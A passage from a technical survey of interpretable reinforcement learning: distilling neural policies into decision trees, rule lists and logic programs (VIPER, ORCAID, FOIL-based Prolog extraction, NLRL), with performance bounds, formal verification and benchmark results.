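On average, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) equals Q(sₜ,aₜ), so each term in the last sum is an advantage:

J(teacher) − J(student) = E[Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ,aₜ)].

This is the performance-difference identity. The advantage is zero wherever a deterministic student takes the same action as the teacher, so the whole loss comes from the states where they disagree.

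For example, suppose a student in the corridor always goes right, so it never gets the key and earns 0. Along the teacher's path, the student and teacher choose different actions only at the start. If the student were in the left cell with the key, it would earn 9 from there, so the advantage of first going left is 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. This equals the difference between the teacher's return of 8.1 and the student's return of 0.

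If the student plays the episode instead, the same argument gives

J(teacher) − J(student) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ))],

where V and Q are now the teacher's values and aₜ is the student's action. Bastani and colleagues use a version of this without discounting. It explains why VIPER collects states from the student's own play and weights them by the teacher's values. They also prove that a related algorithm, Q-DAgger, loses at most about T times its weighted training error. That proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so it does not cover VIPER itself.

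The first version of the identity gives a worst-case bound. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, every value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so no advantage exceeds 2R_max/(1 − γ). The discount weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ). Let ε be the share of that total that falls on states where the student disagrees with the teacher. Then

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2R_max ε/(1 − γ)².

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and 1% disagreement, the bound is 2 × 0.01/0.0001 = 200. This is uninformative because every return in such a task lies between −100 and 100, so no two policies' returns can differ by more than 200 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the student could disagree with the teacher on no more than 0.005% of the teacher's discounted visits, or one in 20,000.

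The bound is weak because it assumes that every disagreement reduces return as much as possible. In a small, fully known environment, researchers can calculate the actual advantages instead, which gives a much tighter bound. Otherwise, 99% fidelity guarantees nothing about return, and researchers have to measure it by running the student.

### Proving properties of a tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. They first considered a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off the walls and a paddle at the bottom must keep it in play. The neural teacher and VIPER's tree, which has only 31 nodes, both lasted the full 250 steps in every test game.

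To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers used the fact that the ball moves in straight lines and every leaf moves the paddle in a fixed way, so the game and the tree together follow linear equations, with a different set in each region of the state space. They then used a solver called Z3 to search for an exception to the claim that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps.

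Z3 found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a node that chooses a safer action in that region. Lengthening the paddle slightly also solved the problem. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

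The neural teacher did not make this mistake, but the researchers could not tell whether it made others. A proof about a tree applies only to the tree, so people who want the guarantee have to deploy the tree instead of the network.

In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart while keeping a pole upright on it. A tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward of 200. Using a linear approximation of the physics, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

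The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning the system returns to its target after a small disturbance. The network and its tree both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers switched to a teacher from classical control theory and copied it into a tree with a linear formula in each leaf. For this tree they found a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target and always decreases as the system moves. They used it to prove, again with an approximation of the physics, that the system returns to the target whenever each of its four state variables starts within 0.03 of its target value.

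The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they measured its robustness, or how far the inputs can change before the action changes. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of states, so a program only has to find the nearest box with a different action. This took less than three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network with the same inputs, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

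### Better trees of the same size

VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's, but they are often not the best trees of their size. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, searched for the best tree directly, without a teacher. For each state and action, their method has a variable x(s,a), the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. It maximises the total reward

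Σ x(s,a) · r(s,a)

under two kinds of constraints. The agent must leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives there, counting arrivals at a discount. And x(s,a) must be zero unless the tree sends state s to a leaf with action a. A standard optimisation program then searches over all trees of a given depth, and can eventually prove that no better one exists.

Vos and Verwer compared this method with VIPER on 13 small tasks. VIPER learned from an optimal policy. All trees had at most three tests on any path, so at most eight leaves, and each run had a limit of two hours. The table shows the average return for some of the tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

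| Task | VIPER | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Direct search did better on eight tasks and equally well on three. It did slightly worse on one other task and clearly worse on tic-tac-toe, which has the most states and for which two hours of search were not enough.

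In the frozen lake tasks, the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the largest lake, the optimal teacher often passes through the right-hand side, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher there. But the small tree could not follow the teacher's route and never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. The tree found by direct search takes a route it can follow to the end.

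The XOR task shows a weakness of CART, which chooses one split at a time. The right action depends on two features in combination, so splitting on either one alone hardly separates the actions, and CART has no basis for choosing its first split.

These results matter more to people who want a readable policy than to people who want to understand an existing agent. A tree that takes a different route across the ice may earn more reward than VIPER's, but it explains the teacher less well. Copying the teacher exactly can also require a much larger tree. In a three-dimensional navigation task, an exact copy of the optimal policy needed 68 tests, while a tree with seven tests earned just as much reward. Direct search requires a complete model of the environment, while VIPER needs only a simulator.

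Small trees trained separately for each agent in a team may also fail to coordinate. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows all the teammates' trees together, one level at a time. It trains each tree only on examples where enough of the teammates' trees would choose the right action.

### Turning predicates into sentences

Thresholds on raw numbers can be hard to interpret, so some methods first translate each state into predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the agent carries the key". *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) uses predicates to let people ask a robot when it would take a certain action. The system collects the states in which the robot took that action and records which predicates are true and which are false in each. It then uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to find the shortest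 logical formula that covers the same combinations of predicates, and inserts the formula into a sentence template.

Suppose the predicates in the corridor are "I carry the key" and "I am in the middle". The agent goes right when both are true and when only the first is true. The second predicate therefore makes no difference, and the answer simplifies to "I go right when I carry the key". Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on hand-written controllers and on policies from reinforcement learning, and report that it helps non-experts find faults.

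*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with this method. The computation needed to minimise a formula with P predicates can grow as 3ᴾ/P, which is about 5,900 for 10 predicates and 174 million for 20. The same condition can also appear in the explanations of two different actions. And if an action occurs at least once under every combination of predicates, the formula reduces to "always" and explains nothing. This happened in two of the four test environments.

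Their own method looks for frequent conditions instead of complete ones:

1. For each feature, fit a small decision tree that predicts the action from that feature alone, and use its thresholds to define levels such as "low", "medium" and "high".
2. Take all recorded states in which the agent chose a given action, and group them with k-means.
3. In each group, keep the most common combinations of levels until they cover 70% of the states.
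4. If a feature has the same level in all of these combinations, include it in the group's condition.
5. Use a template to write the conditions as a sentence. The researchers also tried three language models for this step, but the models left out some of the information.

A language model only translates the user's question into a database query.

Terra and colleagues then turn the sentences into rules that can play the game. They weight each condition by how often the agent took the action when the condition held. In a new state, they select the action with the highest total weight, and if no condition fits, they apply the nearest one. They can then test a textual explanation by comparing the rules with the agent's recorded actions and by measuring the reward earned by following them.

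The results varied widely. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the best rules agreed with the agent on about 93% of recorded steps and completed the task in at least some episodes. In cart-pole, the rules agreed on 73% of steps on average but earned only 17% of the highest reward. They also played badly in Lunar Lander. Terra and colleagues attribute these failures to wrong actions in a few critical states. The rules are also learned only from recordings of the agent's play, so they have the problem that DAgger was designed to solve.

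The fourth environment was a simulated phone network, where the agent tilted antennas up or down to improve coverage and signal quality. The maximum reward per step was 1.

| Policy | Agreement with the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 0.554 |
| Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| New method, two levels per feature | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| New method, six levels per feature | 78.9% | 0.497 |
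| The same, with thresholds tuned for agreement | 80.2% | 0.505 |

The highest reward went to the rules that agreed with the agent least often. The differences are small, but they again show that higher fidelity can come with lower reward. The network's operator might prefer the two-level rules, while someone who wants to know what the agent does should use the six-level rules.

### Slanted conditions and continuous actions

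As the trees for Pong showed, a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many tests to compare two features. On a graph of the two features, the boundary is a slanted line, which these tests can only approximate with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that if each of d features has B possible thresholds, the number of rules for such a boundary grows at least in proportion to Bᵈ⁻¹. With four features, doubling the number of thresholds therefore multiplies the number of rules by about eight. SCoBots avoid this problem by letting the tree test combinations of features that people define in advance.

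Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, learn such combinations from data. Their conditions have the form w·x ≤ b, where x is the state and the weights w and threshold b are learned. Their method is also designed for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, so each rule ends in a linear formula instead of a fixed action. It has four steps:

1. **Collect states.** Run the agent, group the visited states with k-means, and sample new states around the centres of the groups, so that the most visited regions do not dominate. Label each one with the agent's action.
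2. **Grow a tree.** At each node, try many random slanted splits. For each, fit a linear formula to the actions on either side and calculate the average squared error. Keep the best split and, if its error is still too high, adjust it further.
3. **Merge leaves.** Combine neighbouring regions if one formula fits both almost as well as two, then shorten the conditions with the same Quine–McCluskey algorithm that Hayes and Shah used.
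4. **Correct drift.** Refit the rules in a DAgger loop, adding only the states where the rules and the agent differ clearly.

For Mountain Car, this produced only two rules. If any of three linear conditions combining the position x and velocity v holds, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4. Otherwise it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. The method scales x and v to between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. The conditions therefore determine the direction of the push, with its strength given by the formula. The two rules perform as well as the original agent, but a reader still has to work out what the three conditions mean.

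Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other methods on nine control tasks, adding a DAgger loop to each. Ordinary decision trees and RuleFit, which uses rules as inputs to a single linear formula, sometimes earned less than 75% of the agent's reward. Cubist, whose rules also end in linear formulas but test one feature at a time, came closest to ORCAID. Cubist did slightly better than ORCAID on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cubist's models were larger than ORCAID's on every task. ORCAID's main drawback is its running time, which was 30 minutes for Half Cheetah, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

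The rules can also reveal weaknesses in the agent. Many control tasks are symmetrical, so a rule that works when a pole leans left should also work, mirrored, when it leans right. The researchers let mirrored rules override the agent in the matching states. In a task where the agent balances two linked poles, this raised its reward by up to 5%, which means the agent had learned to handle one side better than the other.

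The claim that ORCAID's rules are easier to read has weaker support. The evidence is the number of parameters and ratings by six language models, and the researchers leave a human study for future work.

### What the copies leave out

Errors in rare states are the easiest to miss. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 steps, a student that errs only in that situation still has a fidelity of 99.99%. VIPER can give such a state a large weight, but only if it has occurred in play. Terra and colleagues' method makes the problem worse by discarding the least common combinations. The flaw in the simplified Pong tree did not appear in ordinary test games, and Z3 found it only because it checked every possible starting state.

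A copy can also misrepresent why the teacher chose its actions. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues trained a tree to copy a DQN that saw the whole screen, but the tree's inputs described only the ball and the agent's own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues later found that their deep Pong agents relied on the enemy's paddle. If this DQN did the same, the tree could not show it, because it has no input for that paddle. The tree would still earn the maximum score, since the ball's position predicts the same actions. Even when all the relevant inputs are available, CART may build a tree that tests a feature only correlated with the one the teacher uses.

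Most of these methods also lose the teacher's action probabilities. They label each state with a single action, so a state where the teacher goes left 51% of the time gets the same label as one where it goes left 99% of the time. A poker agent might bluff with a certain hand one time in three, but a tree that copies its most likely action would never bluff with that hand. Garrido-Merchán notes that a teacher that always takes its most likely action can earn more or less reward than the original, because the most likely action is not necessarily the most valuable. Researchers therefore need to state whether a student copies the original teacher or the version that always takes its most likely action.

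Finally, a large tree is hard to understand even though each test is simple. The Pong tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, each of which gives one rule. For Half Cheetah, VIPER's tree has 9,757 nodes and still scores slightly less than the network (4,014 compared with 4,189). A person can explain a single action by following one path through such a tree, but will struggle to see the overall strategy. In Pong, a tree with 127 nodes already scores 20 out of 21, so a reader who accepts a slightly worse player has far fewer rules to study.

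Some of this length comes from the terms the rules use. A tree that tests coordinates needs separate branches for a key in the left corner and a key in the right corner, even if the agent walks to the key in both cases. One rule that refers to "the direction of the key" covers both.

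## Extracting a first-order logic program from a trained policy

The conditions in most of the trees and rules so far test fixed quantities, such as the agent's column. First-order rules can also contain relations between objects, and variables that stand for any object, direction or number. On a grid, such a rule might be

move(D) ← direction(key, D),

which means "move in direction D if the key lies in direction D". A rule of this kind is a clause. The part before the arrow is its head, and the conditions after the arrow are its body.

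Rules that test one coordinate at a time need a separate rule for each boundary between columns to cover every case in which the key is to the agent's left. One such rule is "if the key's column is below 5 and the agent's column is at least 5, move left". An 8×8 grid requires seven of these rules for moving left and 28 for all four directions, and a larger grid requires more.

This repetition also occurs in rules extracted from real agents. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) extracts ten rules from an agent that plays a Mario game. Two of them make Mario go right when there is a brick in a certain cell and a red coin in another, and they differ only in the coin's position. Using a variable for that position could merge the two rules.

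### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that searches for clauses. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define an ILP task by three sets:

- **Background knowledge B:** facts and relations that the user supplies, such as where the key is and what "direction" means.
- **Positive examples E⁺:** statements that the clauses should imply.
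- **Negative examples E⁻:** statements that they should not imply.

The aim is to find a set of clauses H that, together with B, implies as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. ILP systems usually make the closed-world assumption, under which any statement not known to be true counts as false.

Relations can be much more compact than the tables of features that decision trees use. One line of code defines A + B = C for all numbers. Cropper and Dumančić note that a table would need n³ features to cover n numbers, or a million for n = 100.

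There are infinitely many possible clauses, so users restrict the search, for example by capping the number of variables. Bottom-up systems start with very specific clauses and generalise them, while top-down systems start with a clause that covers everything and add conditions. *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) presents FOIL, the best-known top-down system, which extends ideas from table-based learning to relations.

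### A FOIL example by hand

Suppose we record four states of a grid world in which a teacher fetches a key and takes it to a door:

| State | Key lies | Door lies | Carries key | Teacher moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | no | left |
| 2 | up | right | no | up |
| 3 | – | right | yes | right |
| 4 | – | up | yes | up |

We want clauses for move(D). Four states and four directions make 16 pairs. The four pairs that match the teacher's moves are positive examples, and the other 12 are negative.

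FOIL starts with the clause "move(D)" with no conditions, which covers all 16 pairs. It then adds the condition with the highest gain,

p₁ [log₂(p₁/(p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀/(p₀ + n₀))],

where p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the clause covers before adding the condition, and p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards. The gain is high if the condition removes many negative examples and keeps many positive ones.

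| Condition | Positive | Negative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| direction(key, D) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| direction(door, D) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| carries(key) | 2 | 6 | 0 |

FOIL chooses direction(key, D). The clause now covers no negative examples, so it is finished. FOIL removes the two positive examples that it covers and starts a second clause for the other two. This time direction(door, D) has the highest gain, about 3.6, but the clause still covers two negative examples, because in states 1 and 2 the teacher does not go to the door. Adding carries(key) removes them. The result is

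move(D) ← direction(key, D)
move(D) ← direction(door, D), carries(key).

The teacher never moved down in these four states, but the clauses also work when the key or the door lies below the agent. However, FOIL, like CART on the XOR task, can miss conditions that help only in combination. For example, carries(key) had a gain of zero in the first round, although the finished program needs it.

### From a trained network to a Prolog program

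Garrido-Merchán uses a FOIL-style search to turn a trained policy into a program in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of clauses. The first test environment, KeyDoor, has two small rooms with a locked door between them. The agent must pick up the key, open the door and reach a goal in the other room. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. The teacher is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization and then frozen. The method has four stages:

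1. **Query the teacher.** List every state that the agent can reach, which is 16,944 in KeyDoor, and record the teacher's most likely action in each. In environments with too many states to list, DAgger collects the states instead.
2. **Grow the clauses.** Score each candidate clause by multiplying the share of the teacher's visits it covers by the share of those visits in which it gives the teacher's action. Add up to three conditions per clause, and end the list with a default action.
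3. **Run the program.** Prolog tries the clauses in order and takes the action of the first one whose conditions hold.
4. **Edit the program.** Try adding, reordering or deleting clauses, and keep an edit only if it raises the return by at least a margin τ.

The fourth stage needs no test games because KeyDoor's rules are fully known. It finds the value of every state under the program by solving the linear equations V = r + γPV, where r contains the program's expected reward in each state and P its transition probabilities. Each accepted edit raises the return by at least τ, and the return cannot exceed the optimum, so at most (optimal return − initial return)/τ edits can be accepted. No single available edit improves the final program's return by τ or more, but a better program may still exist.

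Garrido-Merchán trained 15 teachers until their most likely actions solved the task at least 95% of the time. The extracted programs had six clauses and reached the optimal return of 0.812 in all 15 cases before any editing. On average, this was 0.038 more than the teachers earned.

### A certificate based on actual advantages

Garrido-Merchán tightens the worst-case bound on a student's lost return with an advantage-gap certificate, which uses the actual cost of each disagreement with the teacher. If the teacher plays the episode and A is the student's advantage function, then

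|J(teacher) − J(student)| ≤ E[Σₜ γᵗ |A(sₜ,aₜ)|].

This follows from the performance-difference identity by taking absolute values. A disagreement between two almost equally good actions contributes very little.

For the corridor student that always goes right, the certificate is 8.1, which is exactly the return it loses. The student disagrees with the teacher only in the start state, which accounts for 10% of the total discount weight, so the worst-case bound is 2 × 10 × 0.1/0.1² = 200.

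For the well-trained KeyDoor teachers, the worst-case bound was typically about 994 and the certificate 0.073. The certificate was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. It also equalled the true difference in return, because the program's action was at least as good as the teacher's in every state where they disagreed. If some disagreements help and others hurt, their effects partly cancel in the true difference but not in the certificate, so the certificate overestimates the difference.

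The certificate is less useful than it looks from these figures, because calculating it requires the student's exact value in every state. Those values already give the student's exact return, so a bound is unnecessary. Unlike the return alone, the advantages can still show which disagreements matter most.

### Transfer to grids of other sizes

The second test used DoorKey, a similar task from the MiniGrid collection. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 teachers on 8×8 grids, extracted programs there and ran them unchanged on smaller and larger grids. One of the programs has these eight clauses:

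1. If there is a path to the goal, take the next step along it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door and carrying the key, toggle the door.
4. If facing the door, toggle the door.
5. If there is a path to the key, take the next step along it.
6. If there is a path to the door, take the next step along it.
7. If the cell ahead is blocked, turn right.
8. Otherwise, toggle.

The first clause applies only once the door is open, since there is no path to the goal before then. A reader can also find faults in the list without running it. The third clause is redundant because the fourth covers the same cases. The fourth looks like a mistake because, if "facing the door" means what it seems to, an agent facing the locked door without the key will try to open it at every step and never leave.

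For comparison, Garrido-Merchán fitted decision trees with CART and a version of VIPER. Some trees used the same relational predicates as the Prolog program, and others used the coordinates of the agent and the objects. The table shows interquartile mean returns and median sizes.

| Policy | 6×6 | 8×8 (training size) | 16×16 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
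| Prolog program | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 clauses |
| CART, relational | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER, relational | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

The coordinate trees failed completely on the new sizes because a test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" means something different on a grid of another size. They also copied the policy poorly on the training size, despite having hundreds of leaves.

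The relational trees transferred as well as the Prolog program, so the transfer is due to the predicates rather than the choice between clauses and trees. The trees also agreed with the teacher in about 98.7% of held-out states, compared with 90.7% for the program. The program's advantage is that it is short and easy to read.

### How much the supplied predicates did

The predicate nav implements "take the next step along a path" with a breadth-first search. It explores the grid outwards until it finds a shortest route around the walls and the locked door, then returns the first action of that route. Garrido-Merchán wrote this search by hand. The Prolog file for one KeyDoor teacher, which contains a similar search, has about 133 lines, of which only eight are learned clauses.

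The method therefore learned which object to approach and when to pick up the key or open the door, but not how to navigate. Researchers could measure the teacher's contribution by starting the editing stage from an empty program with the same predicates. If the editing stage still reached the optimal return almost as quickly, the predicates and the exact calculation of returns would explain most of the method's success.

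The hand-written search also limits what the program explains. The high fidelity of the relational trees suggests that the DoorKey teachers usually follow shortest paths, but not that they find them the way nav does. The Sokoban networks, for example, build routes differently, by extending path segments from both ends. If a network sometimes takes a wrong route, clauses that call a perfect path search will also describe its mistakes poorly.

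Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that the predicates contain knowledge of the task and that the method cannot invent missing ones. Older work on relational reinforcement learning, in which agents learn first-order policies directly, also depends on supplied predicates. A standard test in that work is stacking blocks, where facts such as on(a, b) and clear(a) describe the states. Bueff and Belle, in *Logic + Reinforcement Learning + Deep Learning*, consider this dependence partly an advantage, because experts can use the predicates to speed up learning and to get policies in terms they understand. Coppens and colleagues warn that badly chosen predicates may prevent the agent from learning any good policy.

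*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler predicates, which give only the directions and distances of objects and basic facts about the agent. The method extracts an answer set program, another kind of logic program, from recordings of an agent's play. Each recorded step becomes one example, with the facts about the state as its context. Given those facts, the rules must imply the action the agent took and no other action. ILASP, an ILP system, then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

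In one test, two robots deliver requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. The extracted rules are easy to read. For example, a robot turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point lies to the east. But at the end of training, the rules accounted for only about 30% of the robots' actions. The share was even lower in larger warehouses, although the rules for loading a shelf still worked well.

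Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are hard to capture because one can replace another, as when three left turns equal one right turn. The predicates may be another reason, since they do not include the direction the robot is facing. If "north" is a compass direction, no rule can determine whether going forward leads to a shelf in the north. The predicates also include nothing like a path search. The warehouse is a harder task than DoorKey, with two robots that see only part of it, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the predicates.

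The Prolog program always gives exactly one action because its clauses are in order and end with a default. The warehouse rules have neither an order nor a default, so in some states they may imply several actions or none. They therefore could not control a robot without further instructions.

### Tasks without objects or relations

In cart-pole, the state is four numbers that describe the cart and the pole. It contains no objects for a logical variable to represent, so Garrido-Merchán's clauses are just lists of threshold tests. The method divides each feature's range into B intervals and uses only the boundaries between them as thresholds.

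A two-feature example shows why slanted boundaries need so many of these clauses. Suppose that x and y lie between 0 and 1 and that the right action depends on whether x + y is at least 1. With B = 10, the thresholds divide the square into 100 cells, and any clause must treat all points in a cell alike. The boundary cuts ten cells in half, so even the best list of clauses gets half of each one wrong, an error of 10 × ½ × 1/100 = 5%. With B = 20, the boundary cuts 20 cells and the error is 2.5%.

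With d features, a slanted boundary crosses on the order of Bᵈ⁻¹ of the Bᵈ cells, and the smallest possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/B. Halving the error therefore requires doubling B, which multiplies the number of crossed cells by 2ᵈ⁻¹, or 128 for the eight features of Lunar Lander.

This is the source of Garrido-Merchán's lower bound on the number of rules. But the proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many. The extracted cart-pole lists grew about 13-fold, from nine clauses at B = 2 to about 120 at B = 12, whereas the formula would give 216-fold growth.

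In cart-pole, the teachers typically scored 490. The nine-clause lists agreed with them in about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210. Lists with about 34 clauses scored 473, and those with about 120 scored 480. In Lunar Lander, lists with about 300 clauses scored 155, compared with 221 for the teachers.

Decision trees did better than the lists. In cart-pole, the lists scored an average of 78.5 lower than CART trees and 76.2 lower than VIPER trees over six values of B, and they trailed both in all 15 runs. The coarsest lists account for part of this gap. In Acrobot, the lists scored 15.0 lower than CART trees and 14.0 lower than VIPER trees. They again trailed both in all 15 runs, although Garrido-Merchán calls the Acrobot result a match.

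Garrido-Merchán attributes the losses to the form of the lists, which cannot share tests between clauses as a tree shares them between branches. Using the thresholds that a tree would choose did not close the gap. But any tree can be rewritten as a list with one clause per leaf, so lists can represent the same policies, although they may be longer. The greedy search and the limit of three conditions per clause may explain more of the losses.

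### Editing a program beyond its teacher

The editing stage had nothing to improve when the KeyDoor teachers were well trained. Garrido-Merchán therefore trained another 15 teachers and stopped while their most likely actions still often failed. The unedited programs typically earned a return of 0.603, and ten of them did worse than their teachers did when the teachers sampled actions from their policies. After at most two edits each, 14 programs reached the optimal return of 0.812 and the other reached 0.811. All 15 then did better than their teachers, by about 0.10 on average.

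A language model, Anthropic's Claude, also proposed edits for three of these programs. It identified that the clause for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent without the key could get stuck there. It wrote four new clauses, which all passed the same test and made all three programs optimal. Random search took between 57 and 98 evaluations to repair each program. Three programs are a small sample, but the experiment suggests that a readable program is easier to repair than a network.

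Editing only slightly reduced the programs' agreement with the teacher, but they were poor copies to begin with. When states are weighted by how often the teacher visits them, the unedited programs typically disagreed with the teacher's most likely action 29% of the time, and the edited ones 32% of the time. The programs from the well-trained teachers disagreed only 5% of the time, but always in states where their own action was at least as good, so reading them would not reveal any mistakes the network made in those states.

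An edited program describes a good way to do the task, which may be enough for people who want to use it instead of the network. People who want to understand the network need the unedited program and a record of the edits, so that they can run the network in the states that an edit affects and see what it does. If an agent without the key also gets stuck by the door when the network controls it, Claude's edit corrected the network's mistake; otherwise, it corrected an error in how the program copied the network.

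Coppens and colleagues instead refine their rules to match the teacher network more closely. They let the network play, find the states where a rule gives a different action, and add those states to the rule's training examples. The learning algorithm then splits the rule into more specific ones, which users can view beneath the original. The ten original Mario rules made Mario jump too often to finish the level, but the refined rules earned about as much reward as the network over 50 episodes.

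The method also gives up some detail by counting any action as correct if the network gives it a probability at least 90% of the highest one. This makes the rules much shorter. In a 20×20 grid with the goal in the top right corner, going up and going right are equally good in most cells. The method first produced just two rules, to go right until the last column and then to go up. Further rules then took the agent around a patch of mud near the centre. The rules describe one good route to the goal, but the original agent may go up first.

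## Training logic rules directly by gradient descent

A logic program extracted from a network can describe that network inaccurately. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the logic program itself the policy and training it on the reward. This is hard to do with gradient descent, which needs quantities that change smoothly, because in ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, and a clause is either in the program or not. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) replaced both of these binary values with numbers between 0 and 1. They designed their method, differentiable inductive logic programming (ILP), to learn from noisy or mislabelled examples, which earlier ILP systems handle badly.

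### How logical inference becomes differentiable

A differentiable logic policy chooses an action as follows:

1. It gives every basic statement about the state a truth value between 0 and 1. For example, a formula can turn the distance between a player and a monkey into a value for "the monkey is close".
2. It multiplies the values of a clause's conditions. If "the player is left of the ladder" has the value 0.8 and "the player is on the ladder's floor" has the value 0.9, the clause "go right if both are true" gets 0.72.
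3. It multiplies the value of each candidate clause by a trainable weight and adds up the results. A softmax function keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, because a statement derived by one clause can be a condition in another. If two derivations with values a and b support the same statement, they combine to a + b − ab, a soft version of "or".
5. It turns the values of the action statements into probabilities.

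All of these operations have gradients, so an ordinary policy-gradient method can train the weights.

Suppose an agent has two candidate clauses for going right, "go right if you carry the key" and "go right if an enemy is near". In the current state their values are c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.2, and their weights are w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2. The value of going right is

v = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

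If θᵢ is the softmax input for weight wᵢ, then ∂v/∂θᵢ = wᵢ(cᵢ − v), which is 0.112 for the key clause and −0.112 for the enemy clause. So if going right turns out better than expected, training shifts weight to the key clause, which supported the move more strongly.

A printout of this policy would probably show only the key clause, which has the higher weight. That clause alone gives going right a value of 0.9, but the full policy gives it 0.76. If going left has a value of 0.8, a reader of the printout would expect the agent to go right, while the full policy favours left. The gap between the two values for going right shrinks as training concentrates the weight on one clause. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the full policy would give 0.893.

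### Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning

Jiang and Luo (2019) applied this method to agents in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, NLRL, gives weights to single clauses, which takes less memory than giving them to combinations of clauses, as the original method did. Users supply the basic predicates and the templates that limit the form of the clauses.

Jiang and Luo designed the last step to push the weights towards 1. If the action values add up to 1 or more, the policy divides each by the total. If they add up to less, it spreads the missing probability evenly over all actions. If one of four actions had a value of 0.02 and the others had 0, dividing by the total would give that action a probability of 100%, so training would not raise its value. Under Jiang and Luo's rule, its probability is only 0.02 + 0.98/4 = 26.5%, and the agent can act reliably only if its clauses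 have values near 1.

They tested NLRL on three tasks with four blocks (stacking them, unstacking them, and putting one particular block on another) and on a 5×5 grid where the agent must walk around a cliff. In a windy version of the grid, the agent has a 10% chance of moving down whatever it does. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.02 for each step. The table compares the average returns of the rules with those of a small neural network, first on the training task and then, without retraining, with seven blocks or on a 7×7 grid.

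| Task | Rules, training | Network, training | Rules, larger | Network, larger | Optimum, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| One block on another | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

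The rules clearly transfer better, but the comparison puts the network at a disadvantage. The network has separate inputs for each block, so a fifth block activates inputs that were always zero in training. It also trained from a single starting position, so without wind it didn't need to learn more than one route. In the windy version, where wind randomly moved the agent during training, the network did better than the rules from all three new starting positions on the 5×5 grid.

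In the printed rules for the cliff task, the agent goes up from the bottom row (weight 0.982), right in any higher row (0.990), and down at the right-hand edge.

The clause for going left has a weight of 0.653 but never applies, because it requires a number that is its own successor. Two clauses lead the agent down, with weights of 0.561 and 0.411. They mean the same thing, because one uses an invented predicate that only restates the agent's column, and together they give a value of about 0.965.

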